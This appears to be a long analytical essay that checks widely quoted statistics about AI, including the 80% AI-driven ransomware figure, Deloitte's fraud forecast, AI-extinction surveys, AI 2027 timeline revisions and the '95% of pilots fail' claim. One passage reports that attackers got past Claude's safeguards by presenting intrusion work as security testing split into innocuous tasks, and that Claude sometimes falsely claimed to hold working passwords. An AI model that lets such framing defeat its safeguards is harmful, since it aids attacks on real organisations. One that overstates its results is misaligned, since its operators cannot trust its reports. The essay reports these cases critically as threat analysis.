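The MIT Sloan and Safe Security paper states in its summary that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". The body gives the figure as 80.83%, or 2,272 of 2,811 attacks. This appeared better supported because it was based on recorded attacks, but the paper labelled eight criminal groups as users of AI and counted every attack they had made, rather than identifying AI use in each attack.

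The paper includes a table of the "top 10 AI-associated" groups, and the numbers for 2024 show where both totals came from.

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as AI-driven? |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes |
| Akira | 314 | Yes |
| Black Basta | 189 | Yes |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes |
| FunkSec | 74 | Yes |
| **Subtotal** | **2,272** | |
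| Play | 340 | No |
| Medusa | 199 | No |
| **Total** | **2,811** | |

The ten groups' attacks add up to exactly 2,811, the number that the paper presented as all recorded ransomware attacks. The 80.83% therefore seems to be eight groups' share of the attacks by those ten, excluding all other gangs. It also depends on treating Play and Medusa as groups that did not use AI, although the table's title calls all ten "AI-associated". Counting all ten as AI users would have given 100% under the same method.

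The paper also gives 2,811 in one place as the total for "the 2023-2024 period", but the ten groups' attacks over those two years add up to 5,562. Elsewhere, it states that the top ten groups account for "almost 80%" of all ransomware attacks. This differs from the headline claim and is incompatible with a total that includes only those ten groups.

Labelling whole groups as AI-driven would be a poor method even if the totals were consistent. Gangs such as LockBit rent their software to outside criminals, known as affiliates, and take a share of the ransom. CISA noted that LockBit's many affiliates were unconnected to one another and used widely varying methods. If one affiliate asked a chatbot to translate a ransom note, the paper's method would count all 815 LockBit attacks as AI-driven.

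### The sources cited for the labels

Siegel and colleagues gave a source for each of the eight labels, so readers can check them. The source was a CISA advisory for four groups, which were responsible for three-quarters of the 2,272 attacks.

The LockBit advisory does not mention LockBit using AI. Its only reference to AI is in a list of general precautions, which recommends training employees to spot phishing because systems such as ChatGPT make malicious emails harder to recognise. Three CISA advisories on other gangs describe their methods without mentioning AI. *#StopRansomware* (2024), on RansomHub, describes how affiliates guess passwords, exploit known software flaws and switch off antivirus programs. *#StopRansomware* (2024), on Black Basta, describes how affiliates flooded employees with spam and then phoned them, posing as technical support. *#StopRansomware* (2023), on ALPHV,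 describes similar telephone tricks.

The RansomHub advisory dates the group from February 2024, but the paper attributes 117 attacks in 2023 to RansomHub. That count may include attacks under the software's earlier names, Cyclops and Knight, though the paper doesn't mention including them.

The sources for the other four groups vary in quality. For Akira, the authors cited a web page whose title describes the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a prediction about the year after the attacks they were counting. For Cactus, they cited a security company's account of how it had stopped an attack, and for DragonForce, a page about a single victim. The strongest source is for FunkSec, which the security company Check Point had described as an alleged top ransomware group "powered by AI". FunkSec carried out 74 of the 2,811 attacks, or 2.6%.

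The paper also used "AI" very loosely. It described WannaCry and NotPetya, two programs that spread rapidly between computers in 2017, as "AI-powered" attacks. Both spread by following fixed instructions, as computer worms had done for decades. By that definition, almost any modern attack involves AI, so a company can't learn from the percentage how attackers have changed.

### From a vendor's claim to an MIT finding

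Safe Security sells an AI-based service that estimates companies' cyber risk, and its co-founder was one of the paper's authors. The paper recommends "automated AI driven risk quantification" to defenders and cites a post on the company's website in support. Techzine, a technology news site, reported that two MIT professors sat on Safe Security's board and that the company was funding the collaboration. Gooding explained that the MIT programme that published the paper is a consortium in which companies pay to take part. A figure favourable to a security vendor therefore reached the public under MIT's name, though none of this shows that the authors set out to mislead, and the title page gave their affiliations.

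As the claim spread, writers began to describe attacks by gangs that might have used AI for something as attacks that AI carried out. In September 2025 MIT Sloan promoted the paper in a blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. Sivesind (2025) then wrote in a trade press article, *When Ransomware Meets AI*, that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and added, "This statistic isn't theoretical".

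Late in October the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He objected that it described nearly all the major gangs as AI users without evidence. It even included Emotet, malicious software that had disappeared years earlier. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, had tracked several of the gangs himself. He complained that the paper counted any use of AI by a gang, for any purpose, and never gave its basis for saying that a gang used AI.

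By 31 October MIT Sloan had removed the paper and put up a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". It also gave the blog post a more neutral title. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Michael Siegel responded that the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. The second point is hard to reconcile with a statistic given to two decimal places.

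The figure's effect on policy seems to have been small. Neither Gooding nor TechRadar identifies a law or government report that relied on it, and it circulated widely for less than two months before the withdrawal, whereas ministers used the £400 billion growth forecast for almost two years. The ransomware claim had knowledgeable opponents who could read the cited sources in an afternoon. Even so, not every report of the claim was corrected. *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* notes that TechRadar had reported the claim with little scepticism, then covered the withdrawal without mentioning or linking to its earlier story.

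### Where the critics went too far

Some of the criticism was careless too. Gooding, who writes for the security company Socket, said that none of the CISA advisories mentions AI, but the one on LockBit does. Beaumont accused MIT of claiming that 80% of the attacks involved generative AI, whereas the paper refers to AI of any kind. News reports also noted that Google's automatic search summaries contradicted the figure, but this is not independent evidence, because the summaries draw on web pages, possibly including the critics' own.

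Beaumont also wrote that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". This was too strong even in 2025, because a few cases were already known, though far too few to support the 80% figure. That August, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had described a criminal who used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it to others for $400 to $1,200. It had also described another who used Claude Code, its programming tool, in a data theft and extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations.

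The critics' better argument was that companies investigating break-ins kept finding that attackers had used stolen passwords and software that nobody had updated. Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which Gooding cites, found ransomware in 44% of confirmed breaches in 2025 and no evidence that AI was directing it. These findings are good evidence about how attackers get in but weaker evidence about AI, because a criminal could use a chatbot to write a program or sort stolen files without leaving a trace. Neither the paper nor its critics had measured how often that happened.

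Gooding also recommends a more sober report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which describes gradual uses of AI, such as better-written phishing emails. But that report states that AI-supported phishing "reportedly" made up more than 80% of observed social engineering (tricking people into giving attackers access) by early 2025. The word "reportedly" indicates that ENISA was repeating a number from elsewhere, and that number warrants the same questions as MIT's 80% figure.

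### Deloitte's $40 billion

In May 2024 the consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI could enable annual US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Many people have since wrongly quoted this as a forecast of fraud committed with AI.

Deloitte drew on data from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims. The centre recorded about $12.5 billion in losses for 2023, very close to Deloitte's starting figure. That total covers internet crime of every kind, including investment swindles and romance scams, whether or not the criminals used AI. The $40 billion is therefore a forecast of total losses, with generative AI as a reason to expect them to grow. Deloitte gave the annual growth rate as 32%, which over four years leads to a slightly lower figure:

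$12.3 billion × 1.32⁴ = about $37 billion.

Deloitte's forecast growth of 32% a year is slower than the growth that came before it. Losses recorded by the FBI rose from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $12.5 billion in 2023, or about 37% a year, and ChatGPT appeared only towards the end of that period. At that rate, losses would reach about $45 billion in 2027, so the $40 billion forecast could easily come true without AI making any difference. The FBI's figure for 2024 was $16.6 billion, almost exactly on Deloitte's path, but this doesn't establish whether AI caused the rise. To estimate AI's contribution, Deloitte would have had to compare its forecast with the losses it expected without generative AI, and its headline figure includes no such comparison.

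Deloitte advises banks on fraud and so has an interest in the subject, but its forecast was reasonably clear. It specified the United States and a starting year, and it used the word "could". Most of this is missing from CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, a policy brief published shortly before the 2024 US presidential election. According to the brief, AI-enabled financial fraud rose by 700% in 2023, and "experts" predicted that it would cause losses of up to $40 billion by 2027. The sentence does not mention Deloitte or the United States, and it presents a forecast of total fraud losses as a forecast of losses from AI-enabled fraud.

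The 700% figure had changed in a similar way. It came from Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks, and referred to deepfake incidents in financial technology firms. A rough upper limit, like Singer's for thefts in New York, shows that the brief's two numbers do not fit together. Losses in the FBI's records rose by $2.2 billion in 2023. Suppose that AI-enabled fraud caused the whole of that rise, that other fraud stayed level, and that the 700% applied to money. A 700% increase adds seven times the original amount, so:

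$2.2 billion ÷ 7 = about $0.3 billion in 2022

$0.3 billion + $2.2 billion = $2.5 billion in 2023.

On those generous assumptions, AI-enabled fraud was at most a fifth of Deloitte's starting figure. It would have to grow sixteenfold in four years to reach $40 billion by 2027, whereas Deloitte forecast that the total would slightly more than triple. Victims do not report every crime, so the true amounts are larger, but Deloitte's starting figure also leaves out unreported crime.

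The brief could have made its case without either number. CSIS had also run an experiment in which nearly 1,300 people tried to tell real images, audio and video from AI-generated ones. They were right 51.2% of the time, barely better than chance. This measurement directly supports the brief's argument that countries can't rely on people's eyes and ears to protect them from deepfakes.

### Threat reports from AI developers

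AI companies now publish figures about attacks too. They can see what attackers ask a model to do, which security firms usually can't. They also sell AI for defence, so their misuse statistics are vendor figures in the same sense as McAfee's.

Early reports of this kind were cautious. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI described how five groups linked to foreign governments had used language models for tasks such as research, translation and debugging code. The companies wrote that they had not yet seen particularly novel AI-enabled attacks. Siegel and colleagues nevertheless cited Microsoft's account to support a list of 29 "AI-powered" groups, which they said used deep learning and real-time adaptation.

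In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The attackers presented the work to the model as legitimate security testing and split it into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that AI had carried out 80–90% of the campaign and that people had stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

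It is unclear what Anthropic's 80–90% is a share of. If a model scans 995 computers while a person makes five decisions, including which organisation to attack and when to steal the data, the model has performed 99.5% of the actions. An ordinary scanning program could have performed the same share, and the attack might have failed without the person. The model's share of the working hours, or of the skill required, could be very different. The estimate supports the claim that attackers had automated a great deal of labour, but it doesn't establish how much human expertise they still needed.

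Security specialists, including Beaumont, also complained that Anthropic had published no "indicators of compromise". These are technical traces, such as internet addresses and file names, that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have entered their networks. CISA, by contrast, had listed dozens of addresses connected with RansomHub and warned that some were old. Anthropic had to protect the victims, and the attackers mostly used widely available tools that would have left few distinctive traces. Still, outsiders had to take the company's central claims on trust. Anthropic also first wrote in its announcement that the AI made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

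Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded to the news at once by calling for AI regulation to become an immediate national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence were using dubious studies to frighten everyone. His suspicion about motives also suited Meta, which had released many open models. And Anthropic had little commercial reason to invent some of the report's details, such as its admissions that criminals had got past its safeguards and that Claude had sometimes claimed to have working passwords when it didn't.

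Like security companies, AI developers see only some attacks. Anthropic can monitor how Claude is used, but not what someone does with an open model on their own computer. If attackers move to open models, Anthropic's reports could show misuse of Claude falling while total misuse rises.

### The vendors' defence and the warnings of autumn 2026

Vendors can fairly reply that nobody else has better data. They run the software that detects attacks, and victims call them in to investigate. Governments depend on them too. CISA based its Black Basta advisory on FBI investigations and outside reporting, and the advisory cites several technical studies by security companies. If officials ignored vendors, they would know much less about how attacks work.

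This defence is strongest for individual cases. If a company publishes a malicious program and explains how it works, other specialists can check the explanation by taking the program apart. They have no similar way to check a claim that some percentage of attacks involve AI, because the percentage depends on which attacks the company saw and what it counted as AI. Anthropic's account of a criminal selling ransomware developed with Claude is therefore useful evidence, even though the share of all ransomware that this case represents is unknown.

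Vendors were also right that criminals would make more use of AI, which played a significant part in real attacks by December 2026. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*, December 2026).

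Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) gives one of the few counts. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. People think AI was involved in many of the October breaches, but the regulator's count doesn't measure AI use.

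These warnings don't support the 80% figure, which described 2023 and 2024, because a rise that began in September 2026 can't show what was happening two years earlier. If anything, the timing is evidence against it. Had AI already driven 80% of ransomware in 2024, its share could have risen by at most 20 percentage points. The number of attacks could still have grown, but officials would have had less reason in 2026 to describe a recent change. A false baseline of 80% would also make a real increase harder to detect, because anyone who later measured a true share of 30%, for instance, would conclude that AI's share had fallen.

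The same reasoning applies to McAfee's 2009 claim of a trillion dollars in losses for 2008. In 2020, McAfee and CSIS estimated the annual cost of cybercrime at just over $1 trillion, including about $145 billion spent on security. Cybercrime had grown enormously over those 12 years, so if the later estimate is right, the 2009 figure was probably much too high.

A bad number can also lead companies to buy the wrong protection. Siegel and colleagues used the 80% figure to argue for a broad set of defences, including systems that respond to attacks autonomously and software that predicts future risks. The UK's cyber agency, describing a real rise in attacks, found them faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind. It judged that ordinary security, done well, would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

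## Expert surveys and probabilities of AI catastrophe

Arguments about the worst risks from AI often cite surveys in which experts estimate the chance of a catastrophe, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. The most quoted result is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. It comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, and one popular version is based on answers from 162 people.

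### Degrees of belief

An insurer who gives a driver a 3% chance of crashing this year is usually relying on a measured frequency, since about three in every 100 similar drivers crashed in past years. A researcher who gives AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction has no such records. The 5%, often called a "p(doom)", is a degree of belief, meaning how confident the researcher is that AI will cause extinction.

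Degrees of belief still have to follow the rules of probability. The chance of an event and the chance of its opposite must add up to 100%, and one way for a disaster to happen cannot be likelier than the disaster itself. People who forecast many events can also be checked for calibration, since about one in ten of the events they rate at 10% should happen. A forecast of extinction is much harder to check, because nobody would be left to check it after an extinction, and humanity's survival is compatible with both a 5% and a 0.01% risk.

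A survey can measure what researchers believe, but those beliefs are still forecasts. Surveying ten times as many researchers would measure those beliefs more precisely without adding any evidence about AI.

### Surveys from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. One round, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), had 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. In May and June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers under two assumptions about how fast AI improves up to 2030.

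| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The 10% therefore applies only if progress is rapid. Someone who gave rapid progress a one-in-four chance and slow progress the rest would calculate:

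25% × 10% + 75% × 2% = 4%.

Another 2026 survey, by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, defined a catastrophe as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Its panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). The other survey's threshold was 10% of the world's people, or more than 800 million, so the MIT results, which sound far more alarming, concern very different events.

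Results also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk. Before the event, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%, whereas AI researchers had given 5% in response to a nearly identical question in 2023. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried about AI risk than most.

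### The AI Impacts surveys

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded, some only in part. In 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at any of six venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses (15%). A peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in October 2025.

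| What respondents gave a probability for | 2022: answers and median | 2023: answers and median |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI having an "extremely bad" long-run effect, "e.g. human extinction" | 559; 5% | 2,704; 5% |
| AI advances causing human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 149; 5% | 1,321; 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or such disempowerment | 162; 10% | 661; 10% |
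| AI advances causing extinction or such disempowerment within 100 years | Not asked | 655; 5% |

Questions in the 2022 survey had few answers because the software assigned each one to a random subset of respondents. Some critics mistakenly concluded that most people had refused to answer. In 2023, 96% of those who saw a typical question answered it, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Random assignment avoids bias but not chance variation. With 162 answers, a share of about half could be off by eight percentage points either way.

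The 85% who did not respond in 2023 are a bigger concern. A commenter on Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had ignored the invitation. The response rate alone cannot show whether this happened. If 41% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6% (if no non-respondents would have done so) to 91% (if all of them would have).

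AI Impacts has better evidence that the bias was modest. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and it offered each respondent $50. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so had little reason to take part out of worry, also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. One table in the preprint does suggest a large gap, with 71% of people who had thought a lot about the subject putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. That cannot be right if their median was 5%, as the next table shows. The figures for good and bad outcomes seem to be swapped.

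The answers are not fully consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, yet the question about it drew the higher median in both years. Wording affected dates even more. In 2023 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but of being able to do every *occupation* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events. AI Impacts replies that nobody has replicated that result, and that a researcher who meant one in a million would be unlikely to answer 5%.

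### How "half of AI researchers" spread

The claim may come from either of two results in the 2022 survey. In the first, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, which AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* summarized as "nearly half". In the second, the median estimate for losing control of AI was 10%, which means that at least half of those who answered gave 10% or more.

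In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, said in a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma" that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because of our inability to control AI. Their wording matches the survey question that 162 people answered, except that it leaves out "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Later that month they and the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote a New York Times essay, which AI Impacts lists among the uses of the survey. The essay included disempowerment but left out the inability to control AI, and it attributed the result to half of more than 700 researchers. The survey question that didn't mention control had 149 answers and a median of 5%, so fewer than half of those who answered it gave 10% or more.

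The survey entered policy argument directly as well. AI Impacts' list includes Samuel Hammond's Politico article calling for a "Manhattan Project for AI Safety".

"About half" was a fair summary of the share of respondents in 2022 who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, as long as the writer named the outcome. It is less fair now. That share fell to 38% in 2023, and on the questions that named disempowerment it ranged from 41% to 51%, so "half" is the top of that range. Campaigners seldom mention that a quarter of respondents in 2022 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%.

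Other writers made smaller changes, as people usually do when they cite weak figures. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called the 5% a mean, when the mean was 16.2%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reported a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4% within 100 years, leaving out disempowerment, and cited Wikipedia among its sources. Grace's list of press coverage includes a 2025 headline in The Times that experts "predict" AI will lead to human extinction, although a researcher who answers 5% thinks there is a 95% chance that it won't.

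The preprint helped to spread one mistake by stating in its text that up to 51.4% of respondents gave "greater than" a 10% chance. That is impossible when the median is exactly 10%, so the figure must be the share who gave 10% *or more*, as the paper's chart shows. IFLScience quoted the sentence, and Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, also wrote ">10%".

### No reference class and no theory

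In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to using these probabilities even when they are quoted correctly. They argue that governments must justify restrictions on people's freedom, so a probability can help justify a ban on open models, for instance, only if the forecaster can explain it to someone who doubts it.

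One way to justify a probability is to point to a reference class, a set of similar past events, as an insurer does with drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but we can't infer from these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which tries to model the risk, agrees that there are no precedents "or even close analogies".

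Forecasters reply that every reference class involves judgement. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, gives the example of Greece leaving the euro, which no country had done but which forecasters could compare with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but consider human extinction from AI far more unusual than Tetlock's examples. They are right that such comparisons give little help in estimating its probability. Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities make it possible to see who predicts AI progress well, and that they can be used alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions. Her argument supports forecasting in general but doesn't show that any particular estimate of extinction risk is sound.

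A forecaster without precedents could still calculate the probability of a catastrophe from an accepted theory. Astronomers can do this for large asteroid impacts, because they have observed thousands of small ones and can use physics to calculate how the frequency falls as size increases. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no comparable theory connects technology and government to the loss of control over AI.

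The best reply is to ask experts about shorter steps that people can observe. In a study of AI and biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain test results. Both numbers are still judgements, but a government can check whether models have reached those results. Nobody appears to have done the same for AI extinction as a whole. *The Economics of p(doom)* divides that risk into four component probabilities but reports no known attempt to ask experts for them.

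### No way to score the forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record, which leads people to trust some forecasters without an explanation, cannot justify trust in forecasts of extinction. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction, the outcome is decades away, and ordinary scoring penalizes exaggerated estimates of rare events only slightly.

The Brier score, a common method of grading forecasts, barely penalizes overestimates of very rare events. The penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is one in a million, and it doesn't happen. A forecaster who said 1% gets a penalty of 0.01², or 0.0001, and one who said one in a million gets almost none. On an election, someone who gave the winner 60% gets 0.16, and someone who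 gave 70% gets 0.09. That difference of 0.07 equals the total penalty for 700 of the 1% disaster forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it could take about a trillion forecasts to expose a forecaster whose only fault was never going below 1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since tested how much a forecasting track record helps. In its 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions, debated them and could win prizes. The organisers hoped the two groups would converge, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* noted that they didn't. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

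By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that neither group did better than extending existing trends. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which answers, at least for short-term questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that combining forecasts would help. But people who had predicted well did not tend toward any particular view of extinction risk, so the forecasters' own evidence supports the critics on the point that matters most for policy.

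Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress on four tests. One was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

### Which way the errors run

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. One common scoring rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns a 0% probability to an event that then happens, which encourages cautious forecasters to round up.

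These suspicions are reasonable, but there are also reasons to suspect that the estimates are too low. Field found that many AI experts knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety, so some low estimates may come from people who have not considered the arguments. Experts who underestimate AI's abilities could also give low estimates, since the institute's 2026 panel thought rapid progress would make catastrophe by 2100 about five times as likely. Narayanan and Kapoor set such reasons aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI.

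That principle is about how to act when the probability is unknown, and it doesn't make the probability low. Aryeh Englander raised a similar objection in the comments on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil. He asked how they could say that restricting AI development was likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to argue for that claim in a later essay, but it needs evidence as much as a p(doom) estimate does.

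### A large revision in three months

The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when AI will be able to automate AI research. It became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which this happens in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

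Lifland and Kokotajlo have publicly checked their forecasts more than most. In February 2026, they estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised that estimate to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed and that better models and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident".

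On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The main reason was a report by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The forecasters took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which simple arithmetic reproduces:

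1 + 80% × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

Both inputs are uncertain. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision, METR got 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied its assumptions about how hard the tests were. With the same 80%, that range gives a speed-up from AI of 1.1 to 2.5. METR also removed from its public report the evidence for ruling out computing power as the cause of the acceleration, so outsiders cannot check that step.

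The revision reflects well on the forecasters' honesty and responsiveness, since they were responding to surprising evidence that came from outside the group and could have pointed the other way. It also counts against their August model, because even the model's most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the model was wrong and that they could not firmly establish why. Their added confidence in August was misplaced, and the November forecast could contain a similar error in either direction.

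The new forecast at least has a near date, but people may still disagree at the end of 2027 about whether a superhuman AI researcher has arrived. The forecast defines one roughly by a choice no company will face, between working with only AI researchers and working with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

### What a survey can support in a policy argument

Some policy arguments depend on what AI researchers believe, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in thinking that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply combine researchers' guesses. The AI Impacts surveys refute the claim that no serious AI researcher worries about extinction. They can also show changes of opinion, because AI Impacts has asked nearly identical questions since 2016. And they support spending money to study the risk, which 70% of respondents in 2023 wanted society to treat as a higher priority. AI Impacts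 recommends using the forecasts as rough estimates that call for closer analysis, rather than acting on the exact numbers.

The surveys cannot supply a probability for a cost-benefit calculation. Multiplying the researchers' 5% by a world population of eight billion gives 400 million expected deaths, while the superforecasters' 0.38% gives about 30 million. An official could change the result thirteenfold by choosing one group's estimate over the other's. The 5% also covers permanent disempowerment, which might not kill anyone.

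The surveys also do not show that experts favour a particular policy. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one, so a campaigner who cites the survey in support of a pause is citing a group almost evenly split between slowing down and speeding up.

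## Why refuted figures stay in use

In August 2025 newspapers, citing MIT, reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Within days a business professor read the underlying report and could not work out where the number came from, but people kept quoting the figure. This is an example of persistence, which here means using a figure as evidence after someone has publicly undermined its basis.

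A figure persists only if people still rely on it once objections to it are available, though many of them may never have seen those objections. Thousands of people may repeat a number in the week it appears, but this does not count as persistence because they have no particular reason to doubt it yet. Skills England, for instance, was still publishing the £400 billion forecast months after ministers had a lower one.

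### The interviews behind the 95%

The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA. NANDA began at the MIT Media Lab and designs technical standards that let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, work together. *The GenAI Divide* is based on interviews with people at 52 organisations, survey responses from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, all carried out between January and June 2025.

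They separated general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, from tools made or adapted for a particular task, such as analysing contracts. One chart shows how far organisations had got with each kind.

| Stage reached | General-purpose chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

Out of 100 organisations, then, 60 looked at task-specific tools, 20 ran a pilot and five succeeded. The 95% counts the other 95 as failures, although 80 of them never ran a pilot. Among those that did, the success rate was:

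5 ÷ 20 = 25%.

The same calculation gives 80% for chatbots. It assumes that every percentage in the chart is a share of all organisations, as the executive summary presents them. Elsewhere, Challapally and colleagues were much less consistent about what the 5% was a share of.

| Wording in *The GenAI Divide* | Share of what | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| "95% of organizations are getting zero return" | Organisations | Any return at all |
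| "Just 5% of integrated AI pilots are extracting millions in value" | Pilots | Millions in value |
| "only 5% of custom enterprise AI tools reach production" | Tools | Reaching production |
| "Only 5% of enterprises have AI tools integrated in workflows at scale" | Firms with revenue above $100 million | Use at scale |

These are four different claims, and the chart supports none of them directly. The first is the hardest to defend. A task-specific tool counted as successful only if users or executives remarked that it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved a little money would fail that test even though its return was not zero.

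Another result in the same report is hard to fit with a 95% failure rate. About 67% of tools developed with outside partners reached deployment, compared with about 33% of those built in-house. Any average of those two rates is at least about 33%, so the overall success rate could not be 5%, or even 25%, unless "deployment" meant much less than success.

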